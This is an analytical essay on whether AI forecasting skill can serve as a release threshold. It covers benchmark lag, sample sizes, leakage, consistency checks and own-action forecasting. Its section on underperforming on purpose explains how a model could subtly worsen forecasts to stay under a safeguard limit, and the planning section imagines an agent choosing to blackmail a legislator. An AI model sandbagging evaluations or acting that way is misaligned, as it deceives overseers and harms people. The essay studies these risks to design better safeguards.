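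In October 2025, GPT-4.5 was a worse forecaster than the superforecasters, but it was already fast, cheap and able to answer thousands of questions. A small militia that couldn't afford human experts would have been choosing between GPT-4.5 and its own guesses. For groups like that, the more important change came when AI passed ordinary forecasters. The general public's median forecast ranked second on ForecastBench in 2024, behind the superforecasters, and 22nd a year later.

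A rich government can already hire superforecasters, so it would gain a new kind of advantage only from an AI that was much better than any team it could hire. Small actors gain something new before AI matches superforecasters, so neither group's power changes much when AI reaches that level.

The argument about checking has a similar weakness. Most people can't check a forecast by making a better one, and they lost that ability when AI passed the public, if they ever had it. An organisation that buys thousands of forecasts a day can't afford to have superforecasters check them all, even if the superforecasters are more accurate. But for a single important decision, human experts remain useful after AI matches them. Two forecasters with equally good records often make different mistakes, so a large disagreement is still a reason to re-examine the question. This would stop being true only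 if AI became so much better that the human forecast added nothing.

### No disaster so far

If the summer's results are right, AI has already crossed the line, and nobody has identified a disaster that followed from it. This is evidence against the claim that superforecaster-level AI leads quickly and visibly to catastrophe, though no one is known to have made that claim.

The absence of a catastrophe from July to December is very weak evidence against smaller or slower risks. If parity created a 5% chance of a catastrophe each year, the chance of getting through those five months without one would still be about 98%. Even with a 50% yearly risk, it would be about 75%. Biological thresholds have the same problem, because a company may be right to guard a model that can help make a pathogen even if nobody tries to misuse it that year.

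Some harms would also be hard to recognise. If a party used thousands of private forecasts to decide which judges to pressure and when, the public would see only the pressure, and journalists might attribute its success to cunning or luck. Most of the people who might misuse superforecaster-level AI have also had little time to use it. Astral Codex Ten wrote in November that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind the specialised forecasting systems.

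The results cover only questions that could be settled within weeks or months, often with a price or a long data series to start from, so they don't show that AI has matched superforecasters at everything. An AI could do well on these questions and still be poor at predicting how a small group of generals will behave, or what a new alliance will look like in ten years. Someone who believes those abilities are the dangerous ones can accept this summer's results and still say that AI has not yet reached the danger line.

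The practical case for using parity as a danger line is weaker now than it would have been in 2024. Safeguards work best when a company puts them in place before releasing a model, but several systems near the line are already on sale, and a company can't recall a model that customers run privately. Parity could still be an easy way to flag models that need closer testing for more specific dangers. However, if general models are only six months behind, nearly every new leading model will soon reach parity, and it will no longer help testers decide which models to test first.

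## The wait for outcomes when accuracy decides whether a model is released

A company can test a new model's knowledge of biology in an afternoon using questions with known answers, but it can't score a forecast until the outcome is known. The time between a forecast and its outcome, called the resolution lag, is a problem for any rule that bases a model's release on its forecasting accuracy, whether the limit is parity with superforecasters or some other score.

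ForecastBench lists a new system only after 50 days, because Bastani and colleagues found that a reliable estimate takes about that long. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, first took part on 31 August 2025 and was due on the leaderboard on 20 October. Leading models often lose their lead in less than 50 days. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index of general ability. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on this index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model held it for about seven weeks. If a company waited for its ForecastBench score and its rivals didn't, it would typically release its model just after one of them had overtaken it.

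If the rule bound every company, each would lose the same 50 days, which is tolerable for a product that might be dangerous. Drug makers wait years for trial results. The bigger problem is that a regulator would learn little from the wait.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a new model is better than a reference forecaster by 0.01 Brier points. Both answer the same questions, and the regulator calculates the difference between their squared errors on each one. This difference varies a lot from question to question. If the model gives an event 70% and the reference forecaster gives it 55%, the model does better by 0.11 if the event happens and worse by 0.19 if it doesn't. An average lead of 0.01 is hard to detect among differences that large.

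Assume that the differences have a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 0.15. That is roughly what happens when two forecasters disagree by about 15 percentage points on uncertain questions. The number of independent questions needed is then

((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.15 / 0.01)² = 42² = 1,764.

The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference that isn't there to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 0.01. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many questions, because the formula squares the difference.

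The result depends heavily on the assumed spread. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) reports that the company's system beat the best rival agent in its comparison by 0.010, with a margin of error of about ±0.003 on 1,810 questions. That implies a spread of about 0.065, which would reduce the number of questions needed to about 330. But both systems were AI agents researching the same saved web pages. A model and a panel of people would probably disagree more often, so 330 is better treated as a low estimate.

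Linked questions push the number up. Ten questions about fuel prices, shipping costs and inflation may all depend on whether one war ends, and a forecaster who guesses right about the war will do well on all ten. If questions come in groups of ten and the score differences within a group have a correlation of 0.2, the regulator needs 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as many. For comparison, Metaculus scored its bots on 297 questions in its spring 2026 season:

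| Spread of the differences | Questions needed | Seasons of 297 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.065 | About 330 | Just over 1 |
| 0.15 | About 1,760 | 6 |
| 0.15, in linked groups of ten | About 4,940 | 17 |

At three seasons a year, the wait for the middle row is two years. A comparison with people would take longer, because the professional forecasters answered only 99 questions that spring.

ForecastBench produces 500 questions every two weeks, so it would pass 1,760 within two months. Many of its questions are closely related, though. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a count by ForecastBench's creators in which 3,220 of 6,402 questions came from a single database of armed conflict and unrest and followed a few fixed templates. The human forecasts used for comparison also cover few questions. According to Dominus, they cover 521 dataset questions and only 57 market questions, though the two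 groups count equally. Judging by its p-value, the superforecasters' 0.017 lead over the market price on those 57 questions has a margin of error of about ±0.015, which only new human forecasts will shrink, however long the AI is tested.

### Ten days and 225 questions

ForecastBench also has a preliminary leaderboard, which gives a much earlier indication. The Forecasting Research Institute adds a system once at least 225 of the system's dataset questions have settled, typically about ten days after the system enters. A test on 225 questions would detect a true difference of 0.01 only about one time in six if the spread is 0.15, and less than two-thirds of the time even if the spread is 0.065.

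According to Good Judgment, four Google DeepMind entries ranked above the superforecasters on this leaderboard in March 2026, and only one still did in April. If a rule had required safeguards for any system that ranked above the superforecasters, Google would have had to restrict all four and could have lifted the restrictions on three of them a few weeks later.

The Forecasting Research Institute nevertheless says its analysis suggests that the early results are robust. Both accounts can be true, because a list of a hundred systems can stay in nearly the same order from the tenth day to the fiftieth while a few entries close to the superforecasters move above or below them. Those moves hardly matter to someone choosing a good forecaster, but they can change which systems cross a threshold set at the superforecasters' level. The March ranking was also roughly right about the general direction,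 since 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on the same leaderboard by July.

The early score also comes only from short-range forecasts. ForecastBench (2025) presented a design in which models forecast each standard dataset question at eight distances: 7, 30, 90 and 180 days and 1, 3, 5 and 10 years. After ten days, only the 7-day forecasts can have settled. Questions about next week's share price or riot count have little in common with those that would matter to someone planning a coup, such as whether officers passed over for promotion will stay loyal for the next three years.

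Skill at short-range forecasting may not carry over to longer ranges. FutureSearch ran the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, with two sets of research tools. The two versions tied on questions 30 days ahead, but at 60 days the version with FutureSearch's own tools did better, with a Brier score of about 0.145 against 0.154. FutureSearch has an interest in that result, but a difference that appears between one month and two is a good reason not to rely on a 7-day score when judging forecasts about the next three years.

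### Testing on events that have already happened

Pastcasting avoids the wait by testing a forecaster on questions about past events while withholding later information. FutureSearch's benchmark has 1,907 questions, each with tens of thousands of web pages that the company saved before the outcome was known. If the questions are independent, that is enough to detect a difference of 0.01 even with a spread of 0.15. One run takes hours and costs about $2,000. FutureSearch reports that the rankings resemble those from live questions.

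The main risk is leakage, in which information from after the forecast date reaches the forecaster. Even a small leak can greatly improve a model's score. Suppose that, without leaked information, a model would give a 40% chance to an event that later happened, for a squared error of 0.36. If partial knowledge of later news reports raises its forecast to 70%, halfway from 40% to certainty, the squared error falls by three quarters, to 0.09.

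Leaks can come from the model's training data. Companies publish cutoff dates for this data, but Paleka and colleagues found that these dates are unreliable. A version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 responded that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date. This might have been a guess, since newspapers in October had discussed a possible meeting. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the official cutoff, or using only events after the model's release. Neither suggestion helps much in deciding whether to release a model that finished training last month.

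A common test for leakage compares a model's scores on events before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that this test doesn't work. They tested five leading models only on questions that settled after the models' cutoffs, so none of the outcomes could be in the training data. When they divided the questions into earlier and later halves, four of the five models still showed the pattern that testers take as a sign of leakage. Training legitimately gives models information about the period just before their cutoff, which helps them forecast events soon afterwards but is less useful for later ones. Zhang and Stadie prove that testers can't distinguish this effect from leakage using scores and outcomes alone.

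A tester can get around the problem in two ways. One is to look for a sudden jump in errors exactly at the cutoff, because legitimate knowledge should fade gradually. The other is to compare the model with one known to be free of leakage on the same questions. This requires a comparison model whose knowledge goes stale at the same rate. If the comparison model is too weak to benefit from recent knowledge, the tester will overestimate the leakage.

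Search engines can also leak information about later events. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, and still got prominent results about the city's virology institute, which became famous during the COVID-19 pandemic. The pages were old, but their ranking apparently reflected later interest in them. Other pages carry an old date but contain new text.

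Wang and colleagues took more care in the benchmark they published in October 2026. Their agents could search about 20 million news pages captured before the forecast date. They could also search the live web, but an AI reviewer that wasn't shown the question had to approve each page. The reviewer withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. When the researchers had 3,087 pages reviewed again with more effort, they found 14 that had been approved but contained information from after the forecast date. At that rate, an agent that reads 20 approved pages has about a one in ten chance of reading a page with later information, although most such pages will be unrelated to its question. The news archive alone produced about four fifths of the improvement from searching, so leaks can't explain most of it.

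A model can work out the answer to some questions from their inclusion in a test. Suppose somebody asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a tester reuses the question in 2025. A model that knows the date of the test can infer that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026, so the tester could not yet know that the answer was yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known test had settled early in a similar way, and at least 10% in another were trivial for this reason.

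Leakage usually makes a model look better than it is, so a regulator who relied on pastcasting would mostly err on the side of caution. But a company that wanted to release a high-scoring model could blame the score on leakage, and nobody could quickly prove it wrong. This problem is worst for the newest models. FutureSearch's questions cover May and June 2026, and Claude Opus 5, which came first on them, has a cutoff in May. FutureSearch looked for leakage in several ways and found none, but it still treats Opus 5's result as more provisional than the others.

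Pastcasting is almost useless for long-range forecasts. To grade a ten-year forecast today, a tester has to set the forecast date ten years ago, and every current model has been trained on text about the years since. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the ideal experiment would remove a model's knowledge of modern events and then ask it to predict them. Nobody knows how to remove that knowledge reliably, and a model trained only on old text would be too different from the one awaiting release. So testers have to wait, and the first ten-year forecasts on ForecastBench can't be graded until the mid-2030s.

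### Tests that need no outcomes

Consistency checks test whether a model's forecasts fit together, so evaluators can run them before any outcome is known. If a model assigns a 10% chance to a coup, and a 50% chance to the borders closing if there is a coup, it should assign a 5% chance to both happening. If it assigns 8%, at least one of the three forecasts is wrong. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) found that results on such checks correlated strongly with Brier scores.

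FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* points out that today's best models rarely make such plain errors. The company therefore looks for forecasts that could all be correct but are absurd when taken together. For example, an agent might give an 8% chance that Russia will invade a European country other than Ukraine and a 7% chance that it will invade Austria, which implies that Austria is by far the most likely target. FutureSearch has a model correct such forecasts and measures how much it has to change them. Among nine agents, those whose forecasts needed the least correction also tended to be the most accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.85. The method can be applied to 30-year questions as well as 30-day ones, though nobody can yet check whether it predicts accuracy on the 30-year questions.

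Nine agents are a small sample, and consistency is easy to produce artificially. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of repairing an AI forecaster's answers. Two removed every measured consistency violation, but one improved the Brier score by about 3% and the other made it about 4% worse. The researchers' own method left some violations in place but improved accuracy by 9%. Making forecasts perfectly consistent can therefore make them more or less accurate. If a high consistency score triggered expensive safeguards, a company would have an incentive to lower the score by making forecasts less consistent, which is even easier.

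In a simulated world, researchers can test long-range forecasts without waiting, because a computer can play out a century of a strategy game in an afternoon. The Forecasting Research Institute is using one such game, Freeciv, to study other kinds of forecasts. But a model that predicts a game well may have learned how the game's programmed rulers behave, which would be weak evidence that it can forecast what real governments will do.

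A regulator could also estimate forecasting skill from general ability or from past trends. Bastani and colleagues projected a date for parity that was only a few months too late, but their confidence interval spanned more than two years, which is too wide for deciding whether to release a particular model next week. At the rate they measured, a difference of 0.01 equals about seven and a half months of progress.

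Individual models also depart from the trend. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate model without search, but with search it read less than one page per question, and three other models overtook it. FutureSearch improved GPT-5.5's score by 0.009 just by running it with OpenAI's own agent software, which cost about four times as much. A regulator who knew only a model's general ability could miss a difference of that size.

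### Underperforming on purpose

All these tests assume that the model forecasts as well as it can. A model that recognised a test and had some reason to avoid restrictions could make its forecasts slightly worse. Suppose its honest forecasts are well calibrated, and it shifts each one by ten percentage points, some up and some down. Its expected Brier score would worsen by 0.1², or 0.01. That would move it from 0.155 to 0.165, above a limit of 0.16, so no safeguards would apply. Each forecast would still look reasonable, because sensible people often disagree by ten points.

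The shifts would be harder to undo than a habit of staying too close to 50%, which testers can correct with a formula. Asking the same question many times and averaging the answers wouldn't help if the model shifted its forecast in the same direction each time. Testers could train a copy of the model on questions with known answers and see whether its accuracy suddenly improved more than the training should explain. They could also compare the model's written reasoning with its final number, although a capable model might adjust both.

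Pastcasting may make the test easier for a model to recognise, because a model that detects today's real date can infer that the events it is asked to forecast are over. Live questions are harder to recognise as a test, because ordinary customers ask them too.

A company can get the same result without deception by the model. It can limit the number of searches, use a cheap set of tools or test only one version, and then report the score accurately. Refusals can also distort a score. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol declined some of Wang and colleagues' questions, mostly political ones, and the researchers scored each model only on the questions it answered. Declining may be sensible for a public chatbot, but it means the score covers politics less fully, and a regulator would particularly want to test that subject.

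### Designing the gate

A regulator who still wanted release to depend on forecasting could require a proxy test first, probably pastcasting combined with consistency checks. The test would take days, so it wouldn't delay a harmless model for long. But it would have the weaknesses of both methods and provide almost no evidence about long-range forecasts. After the model passed, customers could also raise its accuracy by building better research tools around it, as bot developers in public contests do.

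Staged access would use live questions instead. The company would release the model to a limited group of approved customers, enter it on ForecastBench and open it to everyone if the results after 50 days were acceptable. This avoids leakage and limits the number of people who could misuse the model while the regulator waits. But a better forecaster gives its users an advantage only while others lack it. If leading models keep their lead for about seven weeks, a 50-day trial would give the approved customers the best forecaster for roughly as long as it stayed the best. Those customers would probably include banks, large companies and government agencies, which can act on good forecasts faster than most. A company could reduce this problem by choosing testers with little to gain, such as universities, but it would learn less about how paying customers use the model.

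A third design would let the company release the model to everyone on condition that it withdraws or restricts access if later results cross the limit. Harmless models would not be delayed, and the regulator could wait for as many outcomes as the sample-size calculation requires. This works only while the company hosts the model, because nobody can recall a copy that customers run on their own computers. Even then, people keep the forecasts they have already bought. By the time 1,760 questions have settled, the company may have released two better models, in which case withdrawing the old one would do little to reduce the risk.

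The designs could be combined, with a proxy test to decide which models need staged access and a withdrawal condition to cover anything that the test and staged access missed. The combination would be fairly good at detecting a sudden large jump in accuracy, since detecting a lead of 0.05 takes only about 70 independent questions even with a spread of 0.15. It would be much worse at detecting the small improvements that have been typical so far.

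All of these gates also fail to cover the company's own use of a model. Staff can use a new model for weeks or months before release, and they may ask it how a competitor will respond to a price cut, whether a bill will pass or which regulators are likely to object to a merger. Access at this stage is even more unequal than in a staged release, because outsiders may not know the model exists.

A company could shorten the wait by having the model forecast live questions from the day staff first use it, and sending the sealed answers to an outside body. Many of the short-term questions would have settled by the release date. However, the company might keep training the model in the meantime, so the early scores could understate the released model's ability. The outside body would also have to trust the company about when internal use began.

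## Forecasting the results of one's own actions

Public forecasting benchmarks mostly test whether an AI system can predict events it has no part in. Choosing between plans requires predicting the effects of one's own actions, as when a company asks an unreleased model how a competitor will respond to a price cut. A system could have an excellent Brier score on the benchmarks and still be little help with such choices. A danger threshold based on that score might therefore miss the skill that matters most for carrying out a harmful plan.

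### Four kinds of forecast

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) distinguishes unconditional, conditional and causal forecasts. An unconditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome, such as a recession next year. A conditional forecast gives the probability of a recession given that another event happens, such as the challenger winning an election. A causal forecast estimates how the challenger's win would itself change the probability of a recession. Forecasts of the results of one's own actions are a special case of causal forecasts.

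- An unconditional forecast, P(Y), is the chance of a recession.
- A conditional forecast, P(Y | X), is the chance of a recession given the news that the challenger has won.
- A causal forecast, P(Y | do(X)), is the chance of a recession if somebody makes the challenger win and leaves everything before the election as it was. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.
- An own-action forecast is a causal forecast in which X is something the forecaster does. An AI agent makes one when it estimates the chance of a recession if it runs the challenger's campaign.

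Conditional and causal forecasts can be far apart even when both are correct. Suppose the economy has a 50% chance of being weak at the next election. The challenger wins with 80% probability if it is weak and 20% if it isn't. A recession follows with 60% probability if the economy is weak and 10% if it isn't, whoever wins. In 100 such elections, the average results would be:

| | Challenger wins | Challenger loses |
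|---|---|---|
| Weak economy | 40 elections, 24 recessions | 10 elections, 6 recessions |
| Strong economy | 10 elections, 1 recession | 40 elections, 4 recessions |
| Total | 50 elections, 25 recessions | 50 elections, 10 recessions |

Someone should put the chance of a recession at 50% after hearing that the challenger has won, and at 20% after hearing that he has lost. But who wins has no effect on the economy. If a donor could install the challenger whatever the state of the economy, the chance of a recession would be 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10%, or 35%, and it would be the same if she kept him out. A trader could use the conditional forecasts to bet on a recession after the results came in. But if he had already placed the bet and wanted to cause a recession, any money he gave to the challenger's campaign would be wasted.

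FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* gives a more realistic example. The company asked Claude Opus 5 about a possible American law to pause the training of the most advanced AI models. Claude gave a 62% chance of an AI accident or attack causing over $1 billion in damage if the law passed in 2026, and 8% if it didn't. It gave the law only a 1.5% chance of passing and reasoned that Congress would probably act only after a major shock, which would also make the damage more likely. It didn't expect the law itself to cause the damage. FutureSearch considers this a well-reasoned answer to a question that a policymaker shouldn't have asked.

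Conditional forecasts suit things the user can't control. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* gives the example of predicting when the US government will lift a restriction on an AI model. The date depends heavily on whether officials made a mistake or found a real risk of foreign access, so a separate forecast for each case is more useful than one vague date.

A forecaster who is about to act has an advantage over an outsider. Finance ministers tend to call emergency meetings when the currency is already falling, so an outsider who hears about a meeting should expect a further fall. The minister already knows about the currency, and she learns nothing more about it from her own decision to call the meeting. But she also has to predict how well she will run the meeting and what she will do afterwards. Forecasting the results of one's own actions therefore requires knowledge of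 one's own skill and future behaviour, which a forecast about somebody else's action doesn't.

### The argument for treating this skill as the dangerous one

The argument for a threshold on own-action forecasting, rather than on accuracy in general, goes like this:

1. Planning means choosing between actions by how likely each is to achieve a goal.
2. An agent that can estimate P(goal | do(action)) for each of its options can pick the best one.
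3. An agent that knows only what will happen has no basis for choosing, however accurate it is.
4. The worst harms from AI would require many well-chosen actions, so safeguards should depend on the ability to choose them.

Suppose a company tells an AI agent to stop a bill. The agent correctly forecasts that the bill has a 70% chance of passing, but it can't choose an action from that forecast alone. It then forecasts the bill's chances under each of its options: 68% if it buys advertisements, 65% if it organises a petition and 40% if it blackmails the committee chair. The agent can now compare its options, and if nothing else restrains it, it will choose blackmail.

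No one appears to have published this argument in full. Forethought comes closest, because one of its proposed tools compares the results of action A and action B, and it warns that its tools could help people scheme. But it doesn't single out causal forecasts as the dangerous part. Metaculus claims only that forecasting is involved in long-term planning and decision-making.

The third step of the argument is too strong. Someone who knows that a government will fall in March can prepare for it without knowing how to bring it down. An agent can also act well without making good forecasts. A tennis player doesn't calculate each stroke's probability of winning the point, and a model trained by trial and error may have learned which actions work without being able to estimate how likely they are to work. A poor score on own-action forecasts would therefore be weak evidence that an agent is harmless.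 A good score would be more informative, but the agent would still have to think of an effective action and be able to carry it out.

### Objections to the argument

Good advice requires the same ability to predict the results of actions. A doctor prescribing a drug needs to know how it will affect her patient. Knowing how people who take the drug usually fare isn't enough, because their outcomes also reflect the illness that led them to take it. Scott Alexander is more excited about conditional questions than ordinary ones because they bear directly on policy, but policymakers usually want a causal answer from them. An AI agent also needs to predict the effects of its actions to avoid accidents. An agent that can't tell that a command will erase a customer's records is more dangerous than one that can.

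This is a strong objection to banning AI systems from forecasting the results of their own actions, but a weaker one to setting a threshold, which could trigger safeguards without removing the ability. But nearly every useful AI adviser would eventually cross the threshold, so the safeguards would have to depend on whether a system only gives advice or also acts on its own forecasts. For example, a company could require a person to approve an agent's more consequential actions.

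Another objection is that a person can supply the actions and rank them. FutureSearch's *Decision*, the documentation for the company's causal forecasting tool, describes how a user enters an outcome and between 2 and 50 alternatives, and the tool gives the chance of the outcome under each. The user then only has to pick the alternative with the highest chance, which takes no skill. For a single decision, a conspirator with this tool can plan as well as an AI agent that makes the same forecasts.

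AI can also come up with the alternatives for the person. In a case study about replacing the head of Meta, FutureSearch has several AI research agents list candidates before its forecaster compares them. A short program could run both steps and pick the top candidate.

Longer plans are harder to make this way. With 50 options at each of five steps, there are 50⁵, or about 312 million, possible plans. At the $8 that Alexander paid for one forecast, comparing them all would cost $2.5 billion. A planner has to guess which few plans are worth examining and reconsider after every step. An AI agent can do this without getting tired, and much faster than a person with a forecasting tool.

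The objection is therefore right that keeping the forecaster separate from the planner provides little protection, at least for simple plans. Testers should measure what a model can do inside a program that lists options and picks the best one, even if the company sells the model only as an adviser.

It may also be possible to assemble causal forecasts from conditional ones, as researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute pointed out to Alexander. In the recession example, a forecaster can consider weak and strong economies separately and then weight them by how likely each was before the election:

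P(recession | do(win)) = P(recession | win, weak) × P(weak) + P(recession | win, strong) × P(strong) = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.35

The conditional forecast combines the same 60% and 10% but weights the weak economy at 80% instead of 50%, because a challenger win is evidence of a weak economy. A model that makes only conditional forecasts can therefore produce the causal answer if told to allow for the economy. This undermines any threshold that treats causal forecasting as a wholly separate ability.

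The method works only if the forecaster accounts for everything that affects both the action and the outcome. If it leaves out a war that would hurt the economy and help the challenger, some of the misleading correlation remains. Accounting for the wrong things also causes errors. If a ceasefire saves lives by persuading militias to disarm, comparing places with equal disarmament will make the ceasefire look useless. Forecasters also have little evidence about what would follow combinations that rarely happen, such as Congress passing a pause on AI training without any shock. Astral Codex Ten reports that at least one company tries to build causal forecasts from conditional ones, but no study has measured how well this works.

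An agent can avoid some of these problems by experimenting. On the forum GreaterWrong, the commenter vin quotes a proposal by the economist Robin Hanson that organisations using prediction markets to make decisions should randomly reject about 5% of the changes they would otherwise have accepted. These rejections don't depend on the state of the world, so a forecast of what happens after one is a forecast of what the rejection would cause. An organisation loses a lot when it rejects a good policy at random, but an AI agent that sends thousands of emails could vary their wording at random and lose almost nothing.

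Experimenting also takes skill. *SciGame*, a benchmark from October 2026, tests whether models can discover scientific laws, some of which the researchers altered so that textbook knowledge would mislead. On one set of altered laws, *SciGame* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 9.7% of the time with inputs the researchers chose and 16.7% with inputs it chose itself. GPT-5.6 Terra, a weaker model, succeeded 8.3% of the time with the researchers' inputs and 1.4% with its own. This suggests that stronger models may learn more from their own actions, although discovering a scientific law is very different from predicting how an official will react to a bribe.

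### How well AI answers conditional and causal questions

The best-known finding about AI and conditional forecasts comes second-hand, from Astral Codex Ten. It reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year before the article appeared, and that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The models seemed not to understand the concept fully. The researchers expected gradual improvement rather than a sudden jump. They thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these questions, but wouldn't guess how it compared with an average smart person. The finding is good evidence that skill at ordinary questions doesn't automatically carry over to conditional ones. But the article gives no scores, and leading models have improved a lot since the test, so it doesn't show how large the gap is now.

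An older test, *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), found a similar weakness. It paired ordinary questions and asked models for the chance that both events would happen, neither would, or only one would. These questions require the same understanding of how events are connected as conditional questions do. Dividing the chance of both events by the chance of the first gives the chance of the second if the first happens.

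On ordinary questions, the best model's Brier score was 0.026 worse than the superforecasters'. With the paired questions included, the gap grew to 0.054. The superforecasters hadn't answered the pairs, so Karger and colleagues multiplied their separate forecasts as if the events were unrelated. This should have put the superforecasters at a disadvantage, but they still did much better than the best model. The models dated from 2024, so this result is mostly of historical interest.

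Testing conditional forecasts on real events is slow because a forecast can't be scored if its condition never happens. A comparison that needs 1,764 settled questions would have to start with almost 118,000 questions if each condition had the 1.5% chance that Claude Opus 5 gave the pause on AI training. Causal forecasts are even harder to test because nobody can observe the same country both with and without a law.

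A game can solve this problem. Lee and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute used Freeciv, a free strategy game in which civilisations build cities, develop technology and fight wars. They stopped each game at turn 60 and gave the models a report with maps and tables of each civilisation's cities, money and inventions. The models then forecast what would happen up to 210 turns later. To test causal forecasts, the researchers copied the saved game, made one change (switching a civilisation to a republic or giving it 500 gold) and let the computer play on.

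For all nine models, the forecasts revised to account for the change were on average closer to what happened in the altered game than the original forecasts were. In a separate pilot with Claude Opus 4.5, however, the Brier score was 0.169 without any condition and 0.360 with the switch to a republic as a condition, which is much worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. A meaningless condition left the score almost unchanged at 0.165, so the conditional wording didn't cause the worse score. The results are compatible if the switch changed the game so much that ignoring it would have led to an even worse score. Taking an action into account can improve a model's forecasts and still leave them badly wrong about the action's effects.

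Lee and colleagues call this part of their work a demonstration, not a full test of causal forecasting. They suggest replaying each starting position many times with different random numbers. Testers could then compare a forecast of 60% with the share of games in which the event happened, instead of with a single result. This would remove the part of the Brier score that comes from chance, which is impossible for real elections.

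The models in the Freeciv study also didn't play the game. They predicted what would happen after the researchers changed something, so the study tested their causal forecasting but not their ability to forecast the results of their own actions.

FutureSearch already sells causal forecasts to people who make decisions. Its tool runs the company's ordinary forecaster with extra instructions to imagine being in the room with the decision maker, consider each alternative separately and assume that everyone else reacts realistically. In July, Scott Alexander had suggested something similar on Astral Codex Ten, simply asking an AI for the causal answer. A prediction market can't give that answer, because it has to pay out on something people can observe. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts weren't enthusiastic when Alexander asked them about using an AI this way.

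FutureSearch claims only that the tool works when one person is making the decision, provides the background, will decide soon and can't easily reverse the choice. Under these conditions, the forecaster doesn't have to guess how the decision came about. In the Meta case study, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61% of the votes, so the board can't remove him. A conditional forecast of the share price after his departure would have to include the effects of whatever had driven him out, such as illness or a scandal. The causal forecast assumes that somebody has replaced him and leaves out the reason.

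FutureSearch thinks the tool works as well as a great human adviser, but bases this on the reasoning it has seen rather than on measured causal accuracy. Its track record comes from ordinary forecasts. If a foundation follows the tool's advice and gives a laboratory $2 million, nobody will learn what the laboratory would have done with $300,000. The tool is evidence that customers want causal forecasts, but not that AI makes them well.

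### Agents that predict their own success

Testers can check within minutes whether an agent correctly predicted that it would complete a task. *Blind Spots* (2026) describes a method for tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. The researchers show the model only the instructions, ask five times for its chance of success and average the answers. They then let it attempt the task repeatedly and compare the average with its success rate. This shows whether a model can predict its own success, but not whether it can choose between different ways of doing the task.

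Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, tested something closer to planning by training a small language model to state, before each action, how likely its current attempt was to succeed. The tasks were household chores in a text-based world, text adventure games and online shopping in a simulated store. He rewarded the model using a version of the Brier score, based on whether the whole attempt succeeded.

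One of Hathidara's measures is how often the model states higher confidence at a step from a successful attempt than at a step from a failed one. Guessing would give 50%. Before training, the rate was between 46% and 58%, depending on the kind of task, and afterwards it was between 68% and 85%. Much of the trained model's performance could have come from obvious clues, such as how long the attempt had lasted. A formula that used only the number of steps and the length of the model's output did better than the trained model on two of the three kinds of task. When he removed the influence of these clues, the trained model still did better than chance.

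He then separated the ability to recognise which tasks the model would fail from the ability to tell which of several attempts at the same task would succeed. The trained model could do the first from its first step, but was much less able to do the second. Planning depends more on the second ability, because an agent that has settled on a goal has to choose between ways of reaching it. Knowing which tasks it will fail could still make an agent with bad intentions more dangerous, because it could avoid failed attempts that would give it away. The model was small and old by 2026 standards, so the work is more useful for its testing method than as a measure of what leading systems can do.

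### Looking further ahead

The Freeciv results suggest that accuracy falls quickly over long horizons. For the nine models that Lee and colleagues examined most closely, the average Brier score was 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead, 0.287 at 150 turns and 0.264 at 210. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25, which is better than the models did at the two longer horizons. The models were also too confident that disasters wouldn't happen. At the longest horizons, about half of the civilisations' treasuries ended below a level that the models had given them only a 10% chance of ending below. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), a companion paper, argues that more capable models make worse forecasts when it matters most.

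These models came out in 2025, and their successors may do better. But *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (October 2026) found a weakness that is especially relevant to planning. It asked six language models to compare pairs of Freeciv positions and predict which would lead to the higher final score. The models were right 77–82% of the time when the civilisation that was ahead also finished ahead, but only 26–34% of the time when it finished behind. Guessing would have given 50%. The models apparently relied too much on which civilisation was currently winning.

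That habit would hurt a planner whose best move makes things worse at first, such as a company that loses money for years to build a better factory. The current score also predicts the final score less well in longer games, with a correlation of 0.81 in games of 60 turns but only 0.12 in games of 80 turns. The researchers used replayed games to train a special judge for these misleading positions, so developers may find ways around the weakness.

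### What a threshold test could measure

A Brier score would be a poor measure of own-action forecasting, because an agent needs to know which option is best more than it needs the exact probabilities. Suppose an agent has three options, with true chances of success of 30%, 40% and 50%, and compare two sets of forecasts:

| | Option A | Option B | Option C | Average squared error | Success rate of its choice |
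|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True chance | 30% | 40% | 50% | | |
| Overconfident agent | 60% | 70% | 80% | 0.09 | 50% |
| Well-calibrated but confused agent | 41% | 40% | 39% | 0.008 | 30% |

The second agent's probabilities are much closer to the truth, but it chooses the worst option, while the overconfident agent chooses the best one every time. A regulator who relied on the Brier score would put safeguards on the second agent, even though the overconfident one needs them more.

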